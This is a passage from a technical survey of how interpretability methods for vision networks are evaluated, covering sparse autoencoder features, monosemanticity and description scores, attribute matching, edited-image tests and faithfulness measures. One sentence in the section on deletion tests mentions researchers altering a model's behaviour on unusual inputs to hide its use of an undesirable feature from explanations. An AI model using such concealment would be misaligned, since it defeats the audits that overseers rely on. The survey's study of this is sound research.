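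The study also compared SAE features with original neurons in DINOv2's last layer, where the features averaged 0.35 and the neurons 0.28 on bird photographs. This is modest evidence that the SAE made the layer easier to describe, but it covers one network and one set of images, with no untrained SAE for comparison. At the three earlier layers tested, between 127 and 181 neurons got no score because both the real and predicted activations were zero throughout, which makes those comparisons unreliable.

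To check the score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues asked participants to describe two features and predict their activations, using three levels instead of eleven. The 16 people with usable answers averaged 0.51 on a feature for tree branches and 0.63 on one for water. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the model's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which suggests that the same images were difficult for both. Two features are too few to show that people understand features with higher scores better.

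The study's main conclusion is that the usual measures of SAE quality mostly disagree. In particular, the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with the description score across 27 SAEs. But Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the monosemanticity score by dividing by the number of pairs, as in the formula printed in the preprint, instead of by the total weight. The three-image example would then score 0.816/3, or 0.27, even if the set contained no other images. Every additional image that doesn't activate the feature would lower the score further.

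Their results therefore largely reflect how often features are active. In all nine combinations of network and image set, the SAE design with about half its features active scored highest, the one with 20% active came second, and the one with 0.8% active came last. The lack of correlation is little evidence about the published score, and their values, from 0.0004 to 0.106, are not comparable with those of Pach and colleagues. The preprint's own results can't have come from its printed formula either, since they include scores of 1.00. None of this affects the finding that good reconstruction did not guarantee a good description score.

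A description can also fail because the model that wrote it saw unhelpful examples. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a study from Microsoft Research, varied the examples and kept the features the same. They scored each description by whether a model could use it to tell which new images activate the feature. The test sets held equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, so guessing would score about 50%. The score is F1, expressed as a percentage. These are the results for SAE features with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, as both writer and judge:

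| Examples shown to the writer | Computer-generated faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 24 | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The most strongly activating images | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Random images above the best activation threshold | 65.0% | 69.9% | 71.2% |

The most strongly activating images gave poor descriptions of the tissue and satellite features. One feature for weakly stained tissue responded most to empty slides, which are as pale as possible but contain no tissue. Relying on the most strongly activating images is therefore a weakness in tests with models as well as tests with people.

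Meissen and colleagues also tried generating pairs of images that differ only in the feature, so that the writer could see what changed. Compared with using random non-activating images, this raised the score for faces from 65.9% to 67.2%, but lowered it for tissue from 68.4% to 60.5% and for satellite images from 69.6% to 65.2%. Glasses are easy to remove from a face, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should show without the water.

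They checked the method on directions trained to detect labelled attributes of the faces. The models' descriptions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true labels. Even correct descriptions score below 100% because the trained directions don't match the attributes perfectly. The check shows that the method can describe a clean, nameable concept, so poor descriptions probably don't fully explain the low scores for SAE features of the same faces. The comparison favours the labelled attributes, though, because people chose them for having names.

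### Models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can also judge a feature's top images directly. In *DUNE*, a model receives grids of nine images and explains whether they share a nameable concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives a 1-to-10 scale for judging seven rows of highlighted image regions. A feature gets 10 if every row fits one clear concept, 4 or 5 if the rows fall into two groups of similar size, and 2 or 3 if there are three or more groups. The neuron for dogs, violins and oceans would get 2 or 3. Unlike an average similarity, this scale doesn't require the images to look alike, so a feature for stripes could get 10 if the model recognised the stripes.

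Some judges use only words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives a language model a list of concept words with relevance scores and asks it to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the words point to a single meaning. If an earlier step has labelled the mixed neuron "dog", "puppy" and "spaniel", the judge will rate it highly because the list doesn't include violins.

Variation in wording can cause the opposite error. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tested a score that measures how much a model's descriptions of a concept's top image patches vary in meaning. The score rated every concept bottleneck model in the benchmark as polysemantic, although the patches for each concept looked alike. *CBM-Bench* attributes this to technical limits of the score. One plausible cause is that a model can describe three patches of the same fur as "fur", "brown texture" and "animal". *CBM-Bench* also points out that coherent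 images don't prove that a feature is monosemantic, because a consistent picture can combine several meanings. If a feature's top images all show a dog on a lead, neither a similarity score nor a judge's assessment of those images can show whether the feature would respond to the dog alone.

### What meaningless features score

Korznikov and colleagues held the concept directions of a language-model SAE near random starting points, and a description-based score barely fell. For each of 200 features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description, and a second copy of the model used it to decide which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

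Fixing the encoder at random values lowered scores much more, because it largely predetermines which texts activate each feature. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so trained features do have an advantage over this control. But 30% is still high for features whose encoder learned only a threshold. This is probably because texts on the same subject produce similar activations, so a random direction sometimes picks out texts that share a describable theme.

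Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP. They chose features that were active on fewer than 0.1% of images and looked at images from four activation levels for each. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than untrained ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp. They report no scores and used no independent raters, so the comparison shows only that attractive examples are weak evidence of training. Klotz and colleagues computed monosemanticity scores and found that they barely separate trained SAEs from untrained ones.

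*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) uses an easier control. It shuffles the encoder's vectors among the images and recalculates the monosemanticity score. The result is the score a feature would get if its images were chosen at random. This corrects for differences between encoders, such as an average of 0.01 with one and 0.48 with another. But beating this baseline shows only that a feature's images are more alike than randomly chosen ones. An untrained feature can also beat it, since similar images tend to produce similar activations in any direction.

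### When scorer and network share a notion of similarity

The C-Score measures similarity in the network's own activation space, where superposition can give unrelated images similar activations. In the two-neuron example, the activations for a dog and a violin have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the two would be scored as fairly similar. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions, but the same problem arises for any two concepts whose directions overlap.

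*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses the SAE itself to measure similarity between images. It describes each image by its set of active features and gives a feature a high score if the images that activate it share many other active features. This needs no outside encoder, but it assumes that the SAE's other features are meaningful. A feature can also score higher because other concepts often appear in the same images. For example, a feature for dog leads would score higher if the images that activate it also tend to activate features for dogs, grass and parks.

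Using a separate encoder reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's features with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and with a smaller CLIP model. Participants agreed with the two versions about equally often, so the choice of encoder made little difference in that study to how well the score predicted people's choices. This comparison covers only differences that people could see in the top 16 images.

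The problem can recur unnoticed when the judge is a model. LLaVA, which Chiaburu and colleagues used to write captions, receives its images through CLIP's image encoder. If CLIP gives two kinds of object nearly the same vector, a CLIP feature may respond to both, and LLaVA may describe both in the same words. The feature would then get a high score even though it mixes two kinds of object. Chiaburu and colleagues did not test CLIP itself, but one of their three networks, SigLIP, also learned from matching images with text.

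The score can also be too low. Suppose a feature responds to photographs taken from above, whatever they show. If the encoder barely represents camera angle, it will treat the feature's images as unrelated and the feature will score badly, although a person might work out the pattern. A different network can't settle whether the encoder or the person is right, because it also fails to capture some patterns. Labels that people attached to the images beforehand provide a more independent check.

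## Tests against annotated concepts and edited images

Human labels let researchers check a feature without relying on a second network's measure of similarity. If people have marked the dogs in a collection of photographs, researchers can compare those marks with the places where a feature activates. They can also edit one labelled property of a photograph and see whether the feature's activation changes.

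### Overlap with labelled regions

This kind of test goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). The researchers merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The test of a convolutional network's unit has four steps:

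1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the region that people labelled with a concept, and add up the pixels over all images. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.
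4. Find the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The cut-off is lenient. Suppose the neuron for dogs, violins and oceans marks 9,000 pixels, a third of them on dogs, and the dogs in the collection also cover 9,000 pixels. The two regions share 3,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.2. The neuron easily passes as a dog detector, and the method keeps only the best label, so the result omits the violins and oceans. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, which doesn't measure how many of those units are monosemantic.

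Bau and colleagues checked the labels with crowdworkers, who saw 15 highlighted images per unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network that the researchers had trained to recognise places, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

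The study also included an early form of random control, in which the researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated units carry the same information but detected 80% fewer concepts, so the network's own units line up with labelled concepts far more often than random directions do. This makes the original neurons a harder baseline to beat than examples of polysemantic neurons suggest.

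### What a fixed vocabulary misses

A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden gets a low score or a misleading label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, shows a unit that people described as a window detector but the method labelled "chequered".

The mismatch gets worse when the labelled images differ from those the network was trained on. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe each neuron with a formula of up to three concepts, so the mixed neuron could be labelled "dog or violin or ocean". They tested a bird classifier on ADE20K, a collection of labelled indoor and outdoor scenes. Some of its neurons matched "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. Although the overlap was real, these labels reveal little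 about how the network recognises birds. One hundred people rated, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in such descriptions were relevant to the task, and the average rating was 1.5.

Their alternative lets the user list any concepts, which a segmentation model then outlines in the images. With bird-related words and bird photographs, relevance rose to 4.3. Users can also add concepts that a dataset lacks. One neuron in a network for recognising places seemed to respond to shops, but ADE20K has no label for shops, so the neuron had been matched with "trade name" and "brand name". The overlap improved after the researchers added the missing concepts.

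The segmentation model makes mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. For the strongest activations, descriptions based on its outlines shared only 56% of their concepts with those based on human labels. Many of the differences were harmless, such as one description using "CD player" and the other "video player".

The choice of score matters as much as the vocabulary. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires for pets and six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

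| Description | Activating images that fit the description | Fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a feature responds to pets, every image that activates it also fits the description "animal", so a test that uses only activating images, as many of the tests with people and models do, can't show that "animal" is too broad. A test that uses only images fitting the description has the opposite problem and can't show that "dog" is too narrow. To test scores, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added false ones until the number had doubled. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed, including IoU, correlation and F1, which always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Plain accuracy failed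 because most images neither show a rare concept nor activate its feature. If a concept appears in 1% of images, a feature that never fires is 99% accurate.

### Matching sparse features to attributes

Klotz and colleagues adapted this approach to SAEs, using labels for whole images. They used bird photographs from CUB, which covers 200 species and has labels for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern and beak shape. They also used everyday scenes from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2.

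They count a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero. A feature that responds strongly to koalas and weakly to violins is therefore on for both, and the violins lower its score for "koala" even if none appears among its top images. The match between a feature and an attribute is

F1 = 2 × (images where both are present) / (images where the feature is on + images with the attribute)

When Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on units whose concepts they knew, correlation, which uses the strength of activations, identified the right concepts more reliably than F1, which ignores it. But when Klotz and colleagues tried a matching method that uses strength, its results on the bird photographs were hardly better than those of an untrained SAE. They also ignore strength because they consider a feature insufficiently disentangled if it signals one concept at low strength and another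 at high strength, and they want such a feature to score badly.

One attribute may need several features, because SAEs often split a concept. Suppose the first five of ten photographs show a bird with a striped belly, and an SAE has these three features:

| Feature | Responds to | On for images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | boldly striped bellies | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| B | finely marked bellies | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 |
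| C | stripes anywhere | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.83 |

Feature C is the best single match, although it also fires for the striped wings in images 7 and 8. The matching procedure instead builds a small group of features one at a time. It selects them with F0.5, a version of F1 that penalises false alarms more than missed images:

1. Feature A has the highest F0.5, at 0.88, compared with 0.76 for C and 0.59 for B. The procedure selects A and crosses off images 1, 2 and 3.
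2. Only images 4 and 5 remain to be explained. On these, B scores 0.71 and C scores 0.33, so the procedure adds B.
3. The group counts as on when either feature is on, which is true for images 1 to 6. Its F1 for the full attribute is 2 × 5/(6 + 5) = 0.91, an improvement on 0.75, so B stays.
4. No striped belly remains unexplained, so a third feature can't improve the score and the procedure stops.

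Crossing off images keeps the procedure from selecting redundant features. For one SAE trained on COCO, groups of up to ten features chosen this way scored 0.34 after a correction for chance, compared with 0.08 for the ten best individual matches.

The procedure doesn't cover every way an SAE can split an attribute across features. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with an SAE that has one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. A striped belly is present when both features are on, but the procedure treats the attribute as present when either is on. It would count every plain belly and every striped wing as a striped belly, and would give this SAE a low score even though its decomposition is sensible. Formulas with "and", like those of La Rosa and Gilpin, could express the combination.

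Choosing the best of many features can raise the score by chance, so the correction subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even the best SAEs scored well below simple classifiers trained on the original image vectors. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in a few features.

### Rediscovering withheld concepts

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) test SAEs as a tool for discovery. Nobody can score the discovery of an unknown concept, so they check whether an SAE finds known concepts whose labels they withheld. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch vectors for ImageNet images. For each category in ADE20K, they found the single feature that best predicted which patches show it.

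Average precision is 1 if every patch that shows the category activates the feature more strongly than every patch that doesn't. In the table, a category counts as recovered if average precision reaches 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 most strongly activating patches that show its category. SemiNMF is a version of NMF that allows negative numbers in the concept directions.

| Method | Mean average precision | Categories recovered | Purity |
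|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.03 | 3% | 0.80 |
| PCA | 0.09 | 8% | 0.61 |
| SemiNMF | 0.09 | 8% | 0.70 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.22 | 26% | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.39 | 58% | 0.79 |

K-means had the highest purity but recovered the fewest categories. A cluster's top patches can all show windows even if the cluster misses most of the windows in the collection, so ranking the methods by top images alone would have given the wrong order.

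The SAEs had more chances of a lucky match than PCA, which had only 256 directions, and the comparison didn't include an untrained SAE. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because k-means did worst even though it had as many clusters as the SAE had features.

The method also worked on specialised images. An SAE trained on fish photographs recovered 70% of ten labelled body parts, though parts that covered few patches were much harder to find. In a third test, the researchers looked for features that distinguish butterflies of two species that mimic each other. They ranked features by

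selectivity = 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability that a random butterfly of one kind activates the feature more than a random butterfly of the other. If p is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8. For each of three pairs, an expert among the researchers examined the five highest-ranked features. Between 60% and 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart, including the top feature every time. The expert judged only these five, so we don't know how many lower-ranked features would also have looked like known traits.

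### Why a match is only a correlation

A feature can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the COCO label "sports ball". Its top four images all related to tennis, but only two clearly showed a ball.

Species cause the same problem in bird photographs. If an SAE has a separate feature for each of several species with striped bellies, the matching procedure could combine those features into an excellent match for "striped belly", although none of them responds to the stripes themselves. The match would fail on a striped bird of a new species.

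Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models on such birds using SUB, a set of 38,400 generated images in which a familiar species has one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for this bird tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. Early in the process, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever the predictions were similar, which carried the yellow crown over to the blue jay. They then gradually let the pictures diverge and discarded the second one.

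The researchers made 500 images for each combination of species and attribute, and a vision-language model selected the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. People then checked a sample and removed unreliable attributes and combinations, leaving 768 combinations.

The table compares results on SUB with results on ordinary CUB photographs. The last column is the average of the two before it. Concept embedding models, a variant of concept bottleneck models, represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score.

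| | Concepts correct on CUB | New attribute recognised | Old attribute rejected | Average on SUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, parts trained separately | 97% | 41% | 52% | 46% |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained jointly | 97% | 34% | 54% | 44% |
| Separate model for each concept | 79% | 0.4% | 100% | 50% |
| Concept embedding model | 81% | 46% | 87% | 66% |
| People | 83% | 94% | 97% | 95% |

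Average accuracy on new and old attributes is a fairer measure than accuracy on new attributes alone, because a model that answers "no" to everything would score 0% on new attributes and 100% on old ones. The model with separate parts for each concept came close to doing so. Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model recognised the new attribute less than 50% of the time, the rate they treat as chance. On the average, however, the concept embedding model was clearly better than chance, while the two standard bottleneck models, which had the best scores on CUB, were slightly worse than chance. These two seem to recognise the species and report its usual attributes.

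Hiding part of a bird leads to a similar conclusion. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) covered the body part that a concept refers to, and the concept embedding model's scores barely changed. They also trained models in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the image. When every bird of a species had the same labels, these models often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

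### Changing one attribute at a time

SUB compares different birds, so it can't show how a feature's activation changes when the same bird gains or loses an attribute. To measure this, Klotz and colleagues built two sets of paired images with Flux2, an image-editing model.

In synCUB, the editor receives a photograph of a bird and a second photograph that shows the desired attribute. It changes only that attribute, for example from a solid to a striped belly, and should preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. In synCOCO, the editor removes one kind of object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects because they could look out of place, such as a car in a dining room.

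They checked the pairs with a classifier trained on the original labels. If it misclassified the changed attribute in either image, people reviewed the pair. For synCUB, they kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs. Edits to COCO's complex scenes failed more often, mostly because part of the object remained. People rejected 36% of the pairs that the classifier had passed, so the final set contains only the 2,534 pairs that a person approved.

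The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) uses these pairs to test the features that the matching procedure selected. An attribute's group is on, with a value of 1, if at least one of its features is active, and off, with a value of 0, otherwise. For each pair, the researchers calculate

δ_add = value after the edit − value before, for the added attribute

δ_rem = value after the edit − value before, for the removed attribute

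TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

Suppose an edit turns a solid belly into a striped one. Features A and B match "striped belly", and features D and E match "solid belly":

| Attribute | Active before | Active after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped belly (added) | none | B | δ_add = 1 |
| Solid belly (removed) | D and E | E | δ_rem = 0 |

This pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. Feature D responded correctly, but E stayed active, so the group for "solid belly" is still on. If E had switched off too, the pair would have contributed the maximum, 1 − (−1) = 2. In synCOCO nothing is added and the maximum is 1, so scores from the two sets are not comparable.

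TAPAScore measures whether the right features respond to an edit, but not whether the others stay unchanged. Klotz and colleagues measured this separately and found that the feature groups for unedited attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. They consider these rates low, but if the 21% rate applies to all 312 bird attributes, an edit that should affect two of them changes about 65 others. Some of these changes may occur because many attributes share features and some edits are faulty, but the result is hard to reconcile with well-separated concepts.

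SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to edits. On birds, SAEs with higher matching scores tended to have higher TAPAScores. On everyday scenes, the two scores were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features, partly because larger dictionaries improved the match but weakened the response.

### Trained, untrained and random features

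To find out which scores can recognise a meaningless decomposition, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. These are the results for CLIP:

| Score | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score, before correction | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | near zero | near zero |
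| Monosemanticity score | little different | little different |
| CKNNA | higher | lower |

CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the network's activation space are also close together in the SAE's features. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines it to count only pairs of images that are among each other's ten nearest neighbours in both spaces. An untrained SAE scores high, probably because it projects the activations onto random directions, which roughly preserves distances. Preserving neighbours is useful for searching a collection of images, but it gives little evidence of whether individual features stand for concepts.

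The matching score and TAPAScore distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, which several popular scores fail to do. This is an easy test, because an untrained SAE has learned nothing about the data. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models would be a harder test. When the researchers predicted labelled concepts from a few features, the best of these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Image researchers could run the matching test and TAPAScore on similar partly random SAEs to see how much each score depends on learning the right directions.

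### Errors in the labels and the edits

Both scores depend on the original labels, and those for CUB are unreliable. Koh and colleagues explain that a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds labelled each attribute, and that some of the options overlap, so one person may call a belly red while another calls it reddish-brown. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head with labels for the body and tail, which are out of view.

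To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its photographs had, but an attribute then counts as present even when it is hidden or that particular bird lacks it. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agree with the labels for individual images about 82% of the time. A model that reported only what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82%, below the concept accuracy of 97% in the table above. Bader and colleagues report a lower agreement of 57.5%, but they counted only attributes that the species label marks as present, and absent attributes are easier to agree on.

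Klotz and colleagues used the labels for individual images, which avoids the species-wide error but keeps the crowdworkers' mistakes. One group of features correctly picked out striped breasts but scored lower because a label was wrong. Another matched "orange upperparts", but three of its four top images showed birds with orange underparts. The labels were right, and the features had captured the colour without its location. Both kinds of error lower the score in the same way and can be told apart only by looking at the images. Label errors also affect TAPAScore, which tests features selected using the labels.

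The edits introduce errors of their own. In a blind check of synCUB, reviewers rejected 11% of the pairs the classifier had passed, and most passed pairs went into the final set without human review. The reviewers also rejected 21% of the pairs the classifier had flagged. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so some faulty ones probably remain in the set.

Even a correct edit may leave traces that people don't notice. The classifier's F1 score was 0.58 on original bird photographs and 0.42 on edited ones, which suggests the edited images differ from ordinary photographs in more than the intended attribute. A feature might switch off because the editor smoothed the surrounding texture, or fail to switch on because the new stripes look artificial. Researchers could measure these side effects by having the editor redraw each photograph without changing any attribute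 and counting how many features switch on or off.

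## Measures of whether the decomposition is faithful to the network

A feature can match its label and respond correctly to every edit, yet the decomposition it belongs to may leave out much of what the network uses. To measure this gap, researchers turn the explanation back into a prediction and compare it with the network's own. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call the rule that does this a surrogate. If φ(x) is the network's output for an image x, E(x) is the explanation and s is the surrogate, the faithfulness error is the average over images of

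d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

where d measures the distance between two outputs. An error of zero means that the surrogate reproduces the network's output for every image.

The result depends heavily on the choice of s and d. A powerful surrogate can make a poor explanation appear faithful. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bottleneck model with enough concepts can be accurate even if its concept directions are random. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the strengths of 768 random directions almost always determine the activations, so a classifier fitted to those strengths can compensate for the directions being random.

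A lenient distance can also hide errors. Suppose the network gives a photograph probabilities of 70% for dog, 20% for wolf and 10% for cat, and the surrogate gives 40%, 25% and 35%. If d compares only the top classes, the error is zero, although the surrogate assigns cat almost the same probability as dog.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Many studies remove concepts from the network's activations instead of building a prediction from the explanation alone. If an explanation has correctly identified what the network relies on, removing its most important concepts should do the most damage. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use two such tests:

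- Concept deletion removes concepts one after another, starting with the most important, and records the network's accuracy. The score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a steep fall scores high.
- Concept insertion starts from blank activations and adds the concepts back in the same order. The score is high if accuracy recovers quickly.

Suppose an explanation has four concepts, and accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 10%, 0% and 0% as we remove them one at a time. If we join these points with straight lines, the area above the curve is 0.75. If we removed the concepts in a less effective order, accuracy might fall to 95%, 80%, 50% and 0%, for an area of 0.31.

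Bhusal and colleagues used these tests to compare their method, FACE, with two older ones, ICE and CRAFT. All three apply NMF to the activations for one class at a time. ICE and CRAFT choose the concepts that best reconstruct the activations. FACE also requires the reconstructed activations to produce similar predictions, by minimising

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

where A holds the original activations, and UWᵀ is their reconstruction from concept strengths U and concept directions W. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the class probabilities q from the reconstruction are from the original probabilities p. The number λ sets the weight of this second term.

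These results are for the network ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class, on images it classified correctly. CelebA is a collection of face photographs, and the researchers used four classes from it, such as grey hair.

| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
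| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

ICE reconstructed the activations best but preserved the predictions worst, so reconstruction error is a poor measure of faithfulness. Checking only the top class can also mislead, because reconstructions of English springer spaniels from ICE and CRAFT kept the correct class but shifted the other probabilities considerably. For trains, CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct class for only 40% of the images.

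FACE's KL divergence is low partly because the method minimises it. The divergence limits how much probability can move between classes to at most √(KL/2) on average. On ImageNet, this limit is 33% for FACE and 35% for CRAFT, so FACE's guarantee is only slightly stronger.

The deletion scores don't follow the divergence closely. On ImageNet, FACE's divergence was only 8% lower than CRAFT's, but its deletion score was 0.14 higher. On CelebA, its divergence was 81% lower and its deletion score only 0.03 higher. The deletion score seems to depend on something besides agreement with the network, and a likely candidate is how unevenly a method spreads importance over its concepts. Bhusal and colleagues also measured this unevenness, and the three methods ranked in the same order by unevenness as by deletion score in all six combinations of network and image collection.

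As an extreme case, suppose a method finds 25 concepts for "rabbit", where the first is the average activation for rabbits and the other 24 contain almost nothing. Removing the first concept destroys the prediction and adding it alone restores it, so the scores for removing and adding concepts are both nearly perfect. But a reader learns from the explanation only that the image resembles an average rabbit.

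For grey hair, CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. This may be true, since networks often use cues that people wouldn't expect, but a higher deletion score is weak evidence for it. Their paper has no user study, so it doesn't show whether the extra term makes concepts harder for people to understand.

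### Objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja reject all deletion tests because, they argue, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Some methods paint over its pixels in grey, others fill the gap with plausible background, and CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero. A grey patch painted over a dog can still show the dog's outline. Deleting one concept can also change the strength of others if their directions overlap. In the two-neuron example, an image with a dog but no violin produces activations of (0.6, 0.8), and the violin direction is (1, 0). Removing everything along the violin direction leaves (0, 0.8), which cuts the dog's strength from 1 to 0.64.

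Their other objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike any the network has processed before. Removing the dog from a lone dog's activations leaves (0, 0), which perhaps no photograph produces. A highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so accuracy may fall because the input is unusual rather than because the concept is missing. Researchers have even changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its use of an undesirable feature from explanations based on those inputs.

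The second objection is weaker at the last layer before classification, where FACE operates, because only a linear step and the conversion to probabilities remain. Deleting a concept with strength z and direction d from the reconstruction lowers a class's score by z(d·f), where f is the class's weight vector, no matter how unusual the remaining activations are. The objection is much stronger for deleted pixels and for earlier layers.

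### A surrogate built from the last layer

Kumar and Ahuja propose a different test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). They want the surrogate to be simple because a person reading the explanation has to do the same calculation mentally. They also want it to use every part of the explanation, including the importance a method gives each concept, and they want the distance to cover all the classes, not just the predicted one.

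They derive the surrogate from the network's last layer, which computes the score of class i as

yᵢ = h·fᵢ + bᵢ

where h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the class's weight vector and bᵢ is a constant. If we divide fᵢ by its length αᵢ, we get a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the formula becomes

yᵢ = αᵢ(h·vᵢ) + bᵢ

In this form, the layer computes how strongly the image's activations point in a direction and multiplies that strength by an importance. For example, if the weights for "dog" are (3, 4), the importance is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Before the constant is added, an image containing only a dog has strength 1 in this direction and scores 5, while an image containing only a violin has strength 0.6 and scores 3.

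SURF applies the same formula to any concept explanation. If a method gives class i K concepts with importances αᵢ₁ to αᵢK, and assigns them strengths zᵢ₁ to zᵢK in the image, the surrogate's score is

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁zᵢ₁ + … + αᵢKzᵢK + bᵢ

The surrogate has nothing to train. SURF then compares the two outputs in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the raw class scores, which are called logits. The probability error is

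½(|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …)

where p and p̂ are the probabilities from the network and the surrogate. This is the share of probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes. In the example with the dog, wolf and cat, it is ½(0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.30.

Kumar and Ahuja report both the probability error and the logit error because each has limitations. The probability error barely reflects differences in the scores of unlikely classes, and the logit error gives the predicted class no more weight than any other. The logit error also counts some differences that don't matter. For example, adding 2 to every class score gives a logit error of 2 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

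### Randomising the explanation

No one knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise about 100 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 collection. The first explanation is exact and consists of the last layer's own directions and importances. The second keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the third makes the directions random too. The error should be zero for the exact explanation and larger the more of the explanation is random.

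The table compares SURF with two older surrogates. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original last layer. ConceptSHAP, another concept method, trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. Each entry shows the probability error, with the share of images that keep the same top class in brackets.

| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
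|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
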